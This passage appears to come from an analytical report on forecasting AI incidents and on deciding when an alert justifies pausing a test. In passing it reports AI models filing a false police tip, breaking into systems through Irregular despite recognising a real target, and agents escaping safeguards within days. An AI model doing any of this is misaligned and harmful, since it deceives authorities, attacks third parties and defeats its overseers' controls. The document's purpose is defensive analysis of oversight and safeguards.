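Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police showed nothing new about ability, but it did show that the model would do such a thing and that Anthropic's controls didn't stop it. The break-ins through Irregular prove that one safeguard was missing. They are also decent evidence about propensity, because one model recognised that its target was a real company and carried on, but they reveal rather little about ability. The Hugging Face attack is informative about ability, propensity and safeguards, which is why people could argue about it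 for months without contradicting each other.

The three estimates also go out of date at different speeds. Once one developer's model can do something, competitors' models usually can within months, so an increase in estimated ability should last. Propensity can change with the next model, as it did between Mythos 5 and Opus 5. A company can repair a safeguard in an afternoon, but the safeguard estimate shouldn't return fully to its earlier level, because OpenAI's agents found a new way out within days of losing the first.

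A change in any of the three can matter to someone forecasting the next incident. If models become twice as capable while developers cut the number of exposed runs by 90%, the number of break-ins could fall sharply. Someone forecasting when criminals will have the same ability should give most weight to the capability estimate, since criminals will choose their own safeguards and can train or instruct a model to be willing.

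### When to act on a weak signal

A forecaster at 20% and one at 80% may both be right to do the same thing, because the decision also depends on the costs. A precaution is worth taking if

p × e × L > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, e is the share of the loss that the precaution would prevent, L is the loss if nobody acts, and C is the cost of the precaution.

After the alert of June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue. Suppose pausing it would have cost $2 million, a serious break-in would cost $100 million, and a pause would prevent half of that loss on average. Pausing is worthwhile if the probability of a break-in is above 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%. At exactly 4%, the policy would break even, although 24 out of 25 pauses would be false alarms.

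But a company with 20,000 alerts can't pause for each of them, since that would cost $40 billion. It can start with a cheaper investigation. If an engineer can investigate an alert for $1,000, and this would also prevent half of the loss when the danger is real, the investigation is worth doing whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 50,000. Most alerts will need no further action. The few that look worse after an hour's investigation may then exceed the 4% probability above which a pause is justified.

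A developer has less reason to pause when others bear part of the loss from a missed warning. If other companies bear four-fifths of the loss, the developer's share is $20 million, and a pause makes financial sense for it only if the probability of the loss is above 20%. Between 4% and 20%, the developer saves money by carrying on, but everyone together is worse off. This is a reason to have outside rules or liability even if the developer's forecasts are excellent.

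False alarms might also make people less willing to respond, which would add to C, though the evidence from hurricanes is fairly encouraging. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of South Carolina, where people evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996 but the storm went to North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to evacuate. But engineers who get several alerts a day may be less patient than people who evacuate once a year.

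Waiting for better evidence is sometimes the right choice, provided the evidence will arrive before the harm does. Replaying an incident in a sealed copy of the network might take a few days. That would have been soon enough after the alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, but would have left little time to spare after the outage on July 5. Pausing the test in the meantime would also have made waiting safer.

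Teams should decide before an alert arrives what probability of disaster would make them stop a test. Dillon believes that near misses change how dangerous a situation feels, rather than how likely people think a disaster is. Two engineers could therefore agree that the probability is 5% and still disagree about stopping, because one of them has seen ten similar alerts pass without harm. If a written rule required stopping the test at anything above 4%, both would stop it.
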